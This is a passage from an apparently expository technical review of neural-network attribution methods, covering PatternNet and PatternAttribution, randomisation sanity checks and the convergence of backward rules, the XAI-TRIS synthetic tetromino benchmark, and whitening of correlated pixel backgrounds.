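| Weight-based | $w\,w^\top x / w^\top w$ | $(y/2,\ -y/2)$ | $(y/2+\varepsilon,\ y/2+\varepsilon)$ | 0.76 |
| Linear pattern | $a\,w^\top x$ | $(y,\ 0)$ | $(\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$ | 1 |

The identity estimator treats the whole input as signal, which is the assumption behind basic LRP. It discards nothing, so $\rho$ can't assess it, and Kindermans and colleagues left it out of their $\rho$ comparison. The weight-based estimator places the signal along the weight vector, as DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation implicitly do. Half of $y$ then ends up in the discarded part.

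The linear pattern comes from maximising $\rho$, which reaches 1 when the discarded part has zero covariance with $y$. If the signal is a fixed direction $a$ multiplied by $y$, this requires $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$, the same formula as in neuroimaging.

### A separate pattern for each side of the ReLU

After a ReLU, it makes no difference to the next layer whether $y$ was −1 or −5. The weights therefore need to cancel the distractor only for inputs that make the neuron fire, and the distractor may look quite different for the rest. Kindermans and colleagues allow for this with a two-component estimator, which has one pattern for each case:

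$$S(x) = \begin{cases} a_+\,w^\top x & \text{if } w^\top x > 0,\\ a_-\,w^\top x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Negative pre-activations need their own pattern even though the ReLU sets them to zero. Without one, the distractor, the part of the input not counted as signal, would contain information about whether the neuron had fired.

Using a single pattern for all inputs can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weights are $(1,-1)$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero. For positive $y$ the input is $(y+\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, and for negative $y$ it is $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon - y)$. The weighted sum is $y$ in both cases. The pattern is $(1,0)$ when the neuron fires and $(0,-1)$ when it doesn't, but the covariance over all inputs averages them to $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The weight-based estimator gives the same pattern, so the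 linear correction changes nothing here.

To find the two patterns, Kindermans and colleagues write the covariance of $x$ and $y$ as a weighted average of two terms, one for firing inputs and one for the rest. They assume that the estimated signal matches each term separately, and solve for the pattern:

$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}.$$

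Here $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs with positive $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The formula for $a_-$ is the same, except that the average over the remaining inputs replaces $\mathbb{E}_+$. The denominator ensures that $w^\top a_+ = 1$, so the estimated signal reproduces $y$.

When the relation between input and output is linear, this formula reduces to the linear pattern, as Kindermans and colleagues state, but only if the distractor averages zero. In the original toy problem, with $y$ again between −1 and 1 but the room light averaging 2, the formula gives $(4,3)$ instead of $(1,0)$, so the suppressor gets nearly as much credit as the informative feature. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the formula with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[y]$. Their version is the linear pattern computed from the firing inputs alone,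 and it gives $(1,0)$ whatever the average light. The difference could matter because the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative and so usually average well above zero.

### Two backward passes

Once the patterns are known, explaining an image takes about as long as computing a gradient. Both new methods use the gradient's backward pass, including its stop at neurons that didn't fire, but replace the weights. If $R_k$ is the value that arrives at neuron $k$ from above, the value that reaches neuron $i$ below it is

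$$\text{gradient: } \sum_k w_{ik}R_k, \qquad \text{PatternNet: } \sum_k a_{ik}R_k, \qquad \text{PatternAttribution: } \sum_k w_{ik}a_{ik}R_k,$$

where each sum covers the neurons that fired and $a_{ik}$ is the entry for input $i$ in the positive pattern of neuron $k$.

PatternNet produces a picture of the estimated signal in the colours of the original image, so Kindermans and colleagues compare it with DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation. PatternAttribution produces a heat map of contributions to the class score, and the natural method to compare it with is LRP. PatternAttribution is a form of deep Taylor decomposition whose reference input is the estimated distractor, $x_0 = x - a_+y$. Because $w^\top a_+ = 1$, the shares a neuron passes down add up to what it received. Some of the total can still be lost, since a share may go to a neuron that was inactive for this image.

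The patterns stay fixed once they are computed. For a given class, the image affects the shape of the map only by determining which neurons fire and which values the max-pooling layers select. Neither varies in a linear model, which explains why PatternAttribution's maps looked so much alike on the 64-pixel benchmark.

### Two experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three dense layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small weight vectors at every position in the image, and each neuron in a dense layer receives all the outputs of the layer below. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers computed the patterns on the first half of the training images, found the best $v$ for each neuron on the second half, and measured $\rho$ on 50,000 validation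 images that they had not used in either step. Computing the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors, and finding $v$ took about a day per estimator.

In the first layer of this network, the weight-based estimator of the signal captured some of the information about each neuron's output, but in the higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better throughout. The linear and two-component estimators had similar scores in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was best in the dense layers.

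The weights' low scores matter because a network might not have needed a correction. If the only noise were independent from input to input, the best weight vector would point in the signal's direction. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 mostly has to cancel structured distractors. They add that this fits the usual view of deep networks, in which each layer makes the output insensitive to another kind of variation.

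The patterns' high scores are weaker evidence, because Kindermans and colleagues derived the patterns by maximising $\rho$ and then graded them by $\rho$. Testing on new images shows that the patterns generalise, but not that $\rho$ measures the right thing. Even by this measure, the linear estimator left considerable correlation in the part it discarded in the dense layers. In theory it leaves none when averaged over all inputs, so the remaining correlation presumably comes from the ReLU or from errors in estimating the patterns.

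In their other experiment, they evaluated whole heat maps without using $\rho$. They divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by the sum of their scores. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replaced 100 patches, about 16% of the image, one at a time with each patch's average colour. After each replacement, they recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally predicted. The faster this probability falls, the better the map identifies patches that affect the model.

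| Ranking of the patches | Speed of the fall |
|---|---|
| Random order | slowest |
| Linear pattern | slow |
| Weight-based estimator | somewhat faster |
| Identity estimator | slightly faster again |
| Two-component estimator | fastest by a large margin |

The linear pattern, which is exactly right for a linear model, gave worse heat maps than either the weights or no correction. Only the version adapted to the ReLU improved on the older estimators, so the correction can't simply be copied from linear models into each neuron of a deep network.

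The ranking also casts doubt on $\rho$. The linear and two-component estimators had similar $\rho$ values in nearly all convolutional layers, yet the linear estimator ranked last of the four and the two-component estimator ranked first. Either the three dense layers account for most of the difference, or a good $\rho$ for every neuron isn't enough for a good explanation of the network.

Faithfulness tests tend to favour suppressors, but this can't explain the linear pattern's poor result, because the two-component estimator also removes distractors and performed best by a wide margin. However, the result comes from a single network and a single collection of photographs.

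Kindermans and colleagues also compare the two patterns visually, using a photograph of a horn. The linear pattern gave a dense heat map and had trouble with colour, while the two-component version gave a crisp one, which they regard as further support for the method.

### Randomising the network's weights

A crisp attribution map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The images it produces closely resemble some attribution maps.

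They therefore test whether a map changes when they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, they randomise the top layer, then the top two layers, and so on down to the input. In the independent version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. They compare each new map with the original using several similarity measures, including the rank correlation of the pixel scores and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

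When Adebayo and colleagues randomised layers of the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and of smaller networks, gradient maps changed as they should. So did the maps of GradCAM, which weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation's maps didn't change, however many layers they randomised. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which kept the maps identical when early layers changed. They still found that Guided Backpropagation's map stayed the same after they randomised the last layer.

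With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline shows through even when the gradient is random. The effect is strongest for images with an empty background, such as handwritten digits.

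Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they predicted more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Its gradient maps differed considerably from those of a properly trained network. But Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape, so an analyst could easily mistake the maps of a useless model for sensible explanations.

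### Why many backward rules converge on one map

Sixt and colleagues extended the test to other methods that modify the backward pass, including PatternAttribution, DeConvNet, deep Taylor decomposition and several forms of LRP. When they randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the PatternAttribution map changed its sign but otherwise stayed much the same. Of all the modified rules they studied, only DeepLIFT clearly passed. (They count basic LRP as a gradient method, since it equals gradient times input in these networks.)

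They can prove why this happens for one family of rules. The $z^+$-rule, a variant of LRP, shares out relevance only among positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\max(h_iw_{ik},\,0)}{\sum_j \max(h_jw_{jk},\,0)}\,R_k,$$

where $h_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. For a given image, the fractions in each layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries. The map is then a product of matrices applied to a vector $r$ that selects the class:

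$$Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r.$$

Multiplying non-negative matrices tends to make their columns point in more similar directions. Each column of $Z_1Z_2$ is a mixture of the columns of $Z_1$ with non-negative proportions, so it lies within the cone that those columns span. Each further matrix tends to narrow the cone. For example, the columns of $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. The similarity rises to 0.976 in the product of two copies and 0.997 in the product of three. Matrices with negative entries need not behave this way. A rotation matrix, for example, keeps its columns at right angles no matter how many times it is multiplied by itself.

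Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, provided the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Such a matrix has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$, so multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of $c$. The upper layers and the choice of class can then change only the scale of the map, and any difference in scale disappears when software adjusts the colours for display.

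Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were identical to within rounding error. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects only to a small area of the layer below.

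For example, when a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the $z^+$-rule on VGG-16 gives almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The map shows where the image contains something noticeable, but not which parts favour one class over the other.

The proof covers the $z^+$-rule and therefore also deep Taylor decomposition in its usual form, one common setting of LRP, and Excitation Backprop. It doesn't cover PatternNet or PatternAttribution, whose matrices can contain negative entries.

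For PatternNet, Sixt and colleagues give a less formal argument. The pattern of a neuron is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, so computing it amounts to one step of power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix until it points in the direction of greatest variation. Even one step brings different weight vectors closer in direction. In the earlier two-channel example, the covariance matrix was $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$. A neuron with weights $(1,0)$ has the pattern $(1, 0.8)$, and one with weights $(0,1)$ has the pattern $(1,1)$. These patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.994, even though the weight vectors are at right angles. Only weights that cancel the shared variation, such as $(1,-1)$, avoid this effect.

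The patterns of VGG-16 show the same tendency. Sixt and colleagues found that in nearly all layers, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than six times the second largest. These two values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its two main directions. They concede that convergence might be desirable for PatternNet if the common direction were that of the signal. But a direction shared by most neurons in a layer describes how the layer's inputs vary in general, and seems unlikely to be specific to one class.

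Sixt and colleagues have no proof for PatternAttribution, because multiplying weights and patterns entry by entry makes the matrices hard to analyse. Measurements on VGG-16 show that these products have one dominant direction more often than the plain weights do, and that in some layers the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. They acknowledge that they examined only one set of patterns.

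Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence directly. Their metric, cosine similarity convergence (CSC), starts with two random vectors at an upper layer, propagates both down with the backward rule, and records their cosine similarity at each layer. If the two become almost parallel, the layers below have removed nearly all the difference between them. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG-16, a residual network and a small six-layer network. Most of the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge, while PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, basic LRP and an LRP setting that weights negative contributions heavily. That LRP setting converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisy maps.

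In convolutional layers, CSC compares the vectors separately at each position, so even when CSC is high, the rule may still be able to shift relevance from one part of the image to another. Another of their tests resolves most of this uncertainty by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

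DeepLIFT escapes because it keeps two accounts and lets them mix. It explains the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input, and it tracks positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ separately. For inputs that lie above their reference values, the positive relevance passed down is

$$W_+^\top r^+ + W_-^\top r^-,$$

where $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the positive and negative weights. Negative weights can thus turn negative relevance into positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, so that each account used only weights of its own sign. The altered DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

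Adjusting only the top of the network doesn't solve the problem. One common recipe uses basic LRP in the dense layers and the converging form of LRP below them. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights mainly made whole areas of the resulting maps brighter or darker, while the fine detail stayed the same.

These findings are consistent with PatternAttribution's success in the degradation test. ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object, so covering the parts that stand out will lower the probability of the right class, whichever class the map was supposed to explain. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such data sets, and the habit of blaming the network when an explanation looks odd, helped to hide the problem. The findings are also consistent with the high $\rho$ values, because each pattern can describe its neuron well even if the chain of patterns loses the information from the network's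 top layers.

The loss may be harmless for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where local features are informative and the disease affects the whole brain. But to explain why a model chose one diagnosis over another, a map must depend on the layers where the model makes that choice.

### Objections to randomisation tests

The most detailed criticism comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped develop LRP, and one also worked on PatternNet. They found that randomisation tests and faithfulness tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. On three ImageNet classifiers, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did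 much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but worse than them on the cascading test with SSIM.

Part of the reason lies in SSIM. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found, so a noisy method may owe part of its good result to the noise.

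A network also keeps some of its original behaviour when its upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. In a residual network, the connections that skip a layer carry information past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

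Strong activations also tend to persist. Suppose one group of a neuron's inputs is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, if the neuron's weights are random and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. Bright areas in the lower layers will therefore tend to stay bright on the map, regardless of the layers above.

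Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They admit that occlusion tests also have flaws, but point out that such tests are at least run on the trained model rather than a random one.

These objections weaken rankings based on SSIM more than they weaken the argument about convergence. CSC doesn't change the trained network or use SSIM, and the $z^+$ theorem doesn't depend on any experiment. Comparing maps for two classes doesn't involve random weights either. Strong activations in the lower layers might explain why those maps look similar, but not why they are almost identical, since gradient-based maps for the same pairs of classes differed clearly. For PatternAttribution, the evidence is still only empirical.

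The outcome of a randomisation test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combines two objects in each image and trains a separate model to recognise each object. The two models' maps should then highlight different parts of the same image. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes meant to improve the measurement. The first is to average over several samples to reduce the influence of noise. The second is to check whether the explanation becomes more complex once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps.

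Researchers still use the original test to check new methods. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises the layers from the top down, from the bottom up and one at a time, and reports that the structure of its maps disappears after the first randomised layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because Binder and colleagues criticised it, but compares absolute scores, which they consider especially misleading because they hide changes of sign.

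## Synthetic images in which the right answer is known

Randomisation tests can reveal that a map doesn't depend on the model, but not whether it highlights the right pixels. The 64-pixel benchmark could test this because its designers chose which pixels carry the class information, but it covered only a linear model on a linear task. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) built a larger collection of images on the same principle, added three tasks that no linear model can solve, and compared sixteen attribution methods on three types of model.

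### How to build the images

Each image has 64 by 64 greyscale pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. In a T, the fourth block sits on the middle of a row of three, and in an L it sits on one end.

| Task | What the image contains | What determines the class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one shape added to the background, in a fixed place | T near the top left, or L near the bottom right |
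| Multiplicative | the same shapes, but multiplied with the background | as above |
| Moving shape | one smaller shape at a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees | T or L |
| XOR | both shapes in fixed places, each either added or subtracted | whether both have the same sign |

The blocks are 8 pixels wide, except in the moving-shape task, where they are 4 pixels wide to leave room for movement. For all tasks but the multiplicative one, the formula for an image is

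$$x = \alpha\,R(Ha) + (1-\alpha)\,G\eta.$$

Here $a$ is an image with ones inside the shape and zeros elsewhere, and $H$ blurs its edges slightly (a Gaussian filter with a width of 1.5 pixels, which sets anything below 5% of the maximum to zero). $R$ shifts and turns the shape in the moving-shape task and does nothing in the others. The background is $\eta$, and $G$ either smooths it or leaves it alone. Before adding the two parts, Clark and colleagues scale them so that shapes and backgrounds have the same total sum of squares over the data set. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, then sets the strength of the signal. In the multiplicative task the formula is

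$$x = (1 - \alpha\,Ha) \odot G\eta,$$

which pulls the background towards zero inside the shape. A final step rescales the whole data set so that its largest absolute value is 1.

Logistic regression does no better than chance on the last three tasks. In the multiplicative task with a noise background, a pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the shape changes the spread of its values but not their average. In the XOR task, the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half.

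There are three kinds of background: white noise, in which all pixels are independent; white noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide; and photographs from ImageNet, cropped, converted to greyscale and shifted to an average of zero. Combining each of the four tasks with each background gives twelve data sets. Each has 40,000 images, of which 90% are for training, 5% for choosing the best version of a model and 5% for testing.

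Smoothing creates the suppressors by correlating nearby background pixels. Away from the borders, the correlation between two background pixels at distance $r$ is $e^{-r^2/400}$, which is 0.78 at 10 pixels and 0.37 at 20. A pixel just outside the T therefore has nearly the same background as a pixel just inside it. A model can subtract the outer pixel from the inner one, as the paint model subtracts the wall reading, although the outer pixel by itself is unrelated to the class.

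### Models, methods and scores

The three models are logistic regression, a four-layer fully connected network, and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers of 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters. Clark and colleagues trained each for 500 passes through the data with no penalty on the weights, and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. They tried 20 values of $\alpha$ for each data set, looking for one at which the suitable models classified at least 80% of the test images correctly.

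The sixteen methods include nearly all those introduced so far: the gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, LIME, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. The other six are a version of GradCAM, permutation importance and four ways of approximating Shapley values. Clark and colleagues generally used the default settings of two software libraries, with an all-zero image as the baseline where a method needs one. They explained only test images that every suitable model classified correctly, and they ignored the signs of the scores.

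They also made four "explanations" that don't involve a model and that any useful method should beat. Two come from edge detectors. The Sobel filter measures how fast brightness changes from pixel to pixel, and the Laplace filter measures how fast that rate changes. The other two are a map of random numbers and the image itself with negative values set to zero.

The correct answer is the set $F$ of pixels where the blurred shape is not zero. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, $F$ contains both places in every image, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the proportion of all importance that falls inside $F$:

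$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|e_i|}{\sum_i |e_i|},$$

where $e_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A method may concentrate on part of the shape without losing points, but it loses points for everything outside. The other main measure uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the map as a heap of sand and calculates the least work needed to rearrange it into an even layer over $F$. If $\mathrm{OT}$ is the average distance the sand has to travel and $\delta_{\max}$ the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, the score is

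$$\mathrm{EMD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}}{\delta_{\max}}.$$

Both scores are 1 for a perfect map, but they differ widely for a useless one. A map of random numbers gets an EMD score of about 0.7 in the moving-shape task and 0.875 in the others, so the range left for good methods is narrow. A score of 0.875 means that the sand travels 11 pixels on average. An evenly spread map gets an IMA score equal to the share of the image that $F$ occupies. The two fixed shapes cover an eighth of the image, or about a fifth with their blurred edges, and the small moving shape covers a few per cent.

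### Maps no better than an edge detector

None of the sixteen methods scored best in every case, and none was consistently near a perfect score. In many cases IMA was 0.5 or less, meaning that at least half the importance fell on pixels outside the shapes. According to Clark and colleagues, popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps and edge detectors. Among the methods they discuss in detail, average IMA exceeded 0.8 in only four cases, all from the convolutional network in the moving-shape task. These were LRP with white noise, LRP with photographs, Integrated Gradients with white noise, and one version of SHAP with white noise.

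The different approximations of Shapley values gave similar results, as did the gradient-based methods. A version of SHAP designed for deep networks was not reliably better on the convolutional network than a general gradient-based one. LIME failed in every task, probably because of the number of pixels, since it did better on an earlier version of the benchmark with images of 8 by 8 pixels. LIME fits its local surrogate to altered copies of the image, and fitting 4,096 coefficients takes many more copies than fitting 64. These failures are a reason to be wary of LIME's default settings, but they don't show that it would fail with more samples or with patches in place of single pixels.

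With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and XOR tasks. This is probably because smoothed noise changes gradually while a shape has fairly sharp edges, so a filter that responds to sudden changes finds the shape easily. The filter contains no information about any model, so its success is not evidence that it explains one. A high score in these tasks therefore proves little, since a method could get one by responding to edges. Adebayo and colleagues also used an edge detector to make this point, but they had no correct answer to score it against.

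Few papers make such comparisons. Clark and colleagues cite a survey in which one in three papers on explanation methods used only selected examples as evidence.

### Correlated backgrounds and uneven signals

In most cases, explanations were worse and more variable with smoothed noise than with white noise. The maps for logistic regression and the fully connected network often showed bands of importance, or "halos", just outside the shapes. A model that cancels the background by comparing the shape with its surroundings would use these pixels.

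Clark and colleagues consider the drop in IMA in the moving-shape task the clearest sign that suppressors cause false positives, but they also changed the strength of the signal. Each cell in the table gives $\alpha$, then the brightness of the shape relative to the standard deviation of the background, then the range of average test accuracies across the suitable models. The relative brightness is a rough estimate from the formula for $x$ and ignores the blurred edges. It doesn't apply to the multiplicative task, in which the shape adds no brightness of its own.

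| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03; 0.12; 88–90% | 0.02; 0.08; 100% | 0.1; 0.44; 86–94% |
| Multiplicative | 0.64; –; 86–100% | 0.04; –; 89–99% | 0.3; –; 91% |
| Moving shape | 0.575; 10.8; 89–100% | 0.375; 4.8; 99–100% | 0.6; 12; 92–100% |
| XOR | 0.1; 0.31; 100% | 0.1; 0.31; 100% | 0.2; 0.71; 100% |

In the moving-shape task, the shape is less than half as bright against smoothed noise as against white noise, so some of the fall in IMA may come from the fainter shape rather than from suppressors. The XOR task uses the same $\alpha$ for both kinds of noise, which makes the comparison fairer.

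The linear task provides some evidence for suppression without relying on any attribution method. The shape is fainter against smoothed noise, yet accuracy rises from about 90% to nearly 100%. Smoothed noise is almost the same across neighbouring pixels, so averaging over the shape can't remove it, but subtracting the surroundings can. The models probably do something like this subtraction.

The table also shows why the tasks cannot be ranked directly by how hard they are to explain. In the linear task with white noise, the shape is about an eighth as bright as a typical fluctuation in the background, and a person would struggle to see it. In the moving-shape task, it is eleven times as bright as a typical fluctuation. Clark and colleagues say that readers should take the moving-shape results "with a pinch of salt" because objects in real images rarely stand out so strongly. They suggest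 using the same strength for all tasks instead. The maps could then be compared for equally visible shapes, but the models would differ more in accuracy, which also affects the quality of explanations.

### Is the problem the network or the task?

In the linear task, Clark and colleagues found that the methods mostly scored about as well on the fully connected and convolutional networks as on logistic regression. So a non-linear model doesn't automatically make the maps worse. A network with ReLUs can solve a linear task by computing something close to a weighted sum, and its gradient then hardly varies from image to image. The methods may have scored well on these networks only because the networks had learned nearly linear functions.

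Results on the earlier 8-by-8 images were somewhat less reassuring. Explanations tended to get worse from logistic regression to the fully connected network, and worse again for the convolutional network, except in the moving-shape task. The larger images are probably the better test, because the convolutional layers used on the 8-by-8 images had only four filters each and such small images contained little for them to detect.

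The choice of network mattered more in the non-linear tasks. The convolutional network produced better maps in the moving-shape task, while the fully connected network did relatively well in the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues relate this to how a convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, which lets it recognise a shape wherever it appears. A fully connected network has to learn each position separately, so its maps might include places where the shape appears in other images. This would resemble the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found, but nobody has checked for it here.

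The models' accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. With smoothed backgrounds, both networks classified more than 99% of the moving shapes correctly, yet the convolutional network had clearly higher IMA for a few of the methods. With white noise the accuracies were 89% and 100%, so the two networks are closely matched only on the smoothed data set. Clark and colleagues worry that a user who picks one of two equally accurate networks may get a misleading map without realising that the other would have given a better one. But the networks may also use different pixels, and then faithful maps of them should differ. Comparing a map only with the shape therefore can't distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that relies on other pixels.

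### PatternNet and PatternAttribution on the four tasks

The neuron-by-neuron correction did well on the linear task, as on the 64-pixel benchmark. For logistic regression and the fully connected network with white noise, PatternAttribution had the highest IMA of all the methods. Performance was much less reliable on the non-linear tasks, and worse when the shape moved than when it stayed in place. The exception was XOR, where the two pattern methods outperformed all the others.

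This success may seem odd, since a single pattern for the whole model was blank for the product of two signals, and XOR is the same problem with signals that are only ever 1 or −1. The difference is that PatternNet looks at individual neurons. Suppose $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the signs of the two shapes, $d$ is background with mean zero, and the inputs are

$$x = (s_1 + d,\; s_2,\; d).$$

A network can solve the task with two hidden neurons, whose sums before the ReLU are

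$$z = x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = s_1 + s_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -z.$$

The output $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is 2 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. Its covariance with every input is zero, so the overall pattern is blank. But $z$ itself has covariances of 1, 1 and 0 with the three inputs, so the first neuron's pattern is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. It includes both shapes and leaves out the suppressor. (Kindermans and colleagues' separate pattern for firing inputs comes out the same.)

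Clark and colleagues say this result arises because the patterns tend to reproduce the complete signal. In the XOR task, that signal is both shapes, which appear in every image. Keeping the shapes in fixed positions also helps, because the patterns stay the same from one image to the next. When a shape moves between images, a fully connected neuron's pattern mixes the positions where it appeared.

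Good scores in the fixed-position tasks are weak evidence that a method can explain individual predictions, because one unchanging picture of the two shapes would be a perfect answer for every image in the linear, multiplicative and XOR tasks. Only the moving-shape task requires the map to change from image to image, and the pattern methods do poorly on it.

The XOR result is also limited because the best scores that Clark and colleagues single out are with white noise, where there are no suppressors to remove, and because they report no pattern scores for the convolutional network. PatternNet, PatternAttribution and deep Taylor decomposition needed copies of the models in a different software library, and the convolutional copies failed to train properly on XOR. On the 8-by-8 images, the pattern methods didn't outperform the other methods in most settings. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions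 in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* uses the larger images to test a pattern computed separately around each input.

### What counts as a correct map

Importance assigned to a suppressor is by definition a mistake in this benchmark, for the reasons Haufe and colleagues give for their statistical association property. A halo therefore lowers the score even if the model does compare the shape with its surroundings. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), who present *EXACT*, an online platform built around these and similar data sets, write that a model should ideally learn only the patterns that define the classes, but that models in practice also use suppressors. They infer this from the explanations, which is shaky because the explanations are what is being tested. A more direct check would be to scramble the pixels around the shape and measure the loss of accuracy, which would show how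 much of a halo reflects the model.

The correct answers don't follow one rule in all four tasks, either. Clark and colleagues say that the chosen pixels in the three fixed-position tasks depend statistically on the class. For single pixels, this is true of the linear and multiplicative tasks but not of XOR, where each pixel has the same distribution in both classes. Only a pixel from the T together with one from the L gives information about the class. The XOR answer is therefore justified by how the images were made, which Clark and colleagues also accept as a reason to call a feature important. This is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark's standard broader than association between single features and the target.

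The moving-shape task uses a narrower standard, which counts only the pixels in the shape itself. The T and the L differ only in where the fourth block is attached to the row of three, so an empty space beside the row can be as informative as a filled one. In the linear task, Clark and colleagues count the empty place where the other shape could have been. By the same reasoning, some of the empty spaces around a moving shape should count too. An explanation that highlights one of these spaces would score lower under IMA, but only slightly lower under EMD, because the space is next to the shape.

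On an 8-by-8 example, EMD also gives a better score to a map that highlights part of the shape than to one that highlights its outline, although a network may use the outline to recognise the shape. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and they accept that the benchmark could lead someone to reject a method that works well enough on real data. They also plan to rescale EMD so that a random map scores zero, which would make differences between methods easier to see.

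### Removing the correlations first

If correlated pixels cause the trouble, one could remove the correlations before training the model. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried this on the 8-by-8 images with smoothed backgrounds. Whitening replaces the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Many such combinations exist, and the study chose ones in which each new feature still corresponds to one original pixel, so that the importance scores still form a picture. They tested five transformations:

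- Sphering multiplies the data by $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix.
- Optimal signal preservation starts from the correlation matrix instead, so that differences in variance between pixels don't influence the mixing.
- Symmetric orthogonalisation keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones. In the version used here it is almost the same as optimal signal preservation.
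- Cholesky whitening goes through the pixels in order, row by row from the top left. It only rescales the first pixel, then removes from each later pixel whatever the earlier ones can predict.
- Partial regression removes from each pixel whatever all the others together can predict. The results are generally still correlated, so it isn't whitening in the strict sense.

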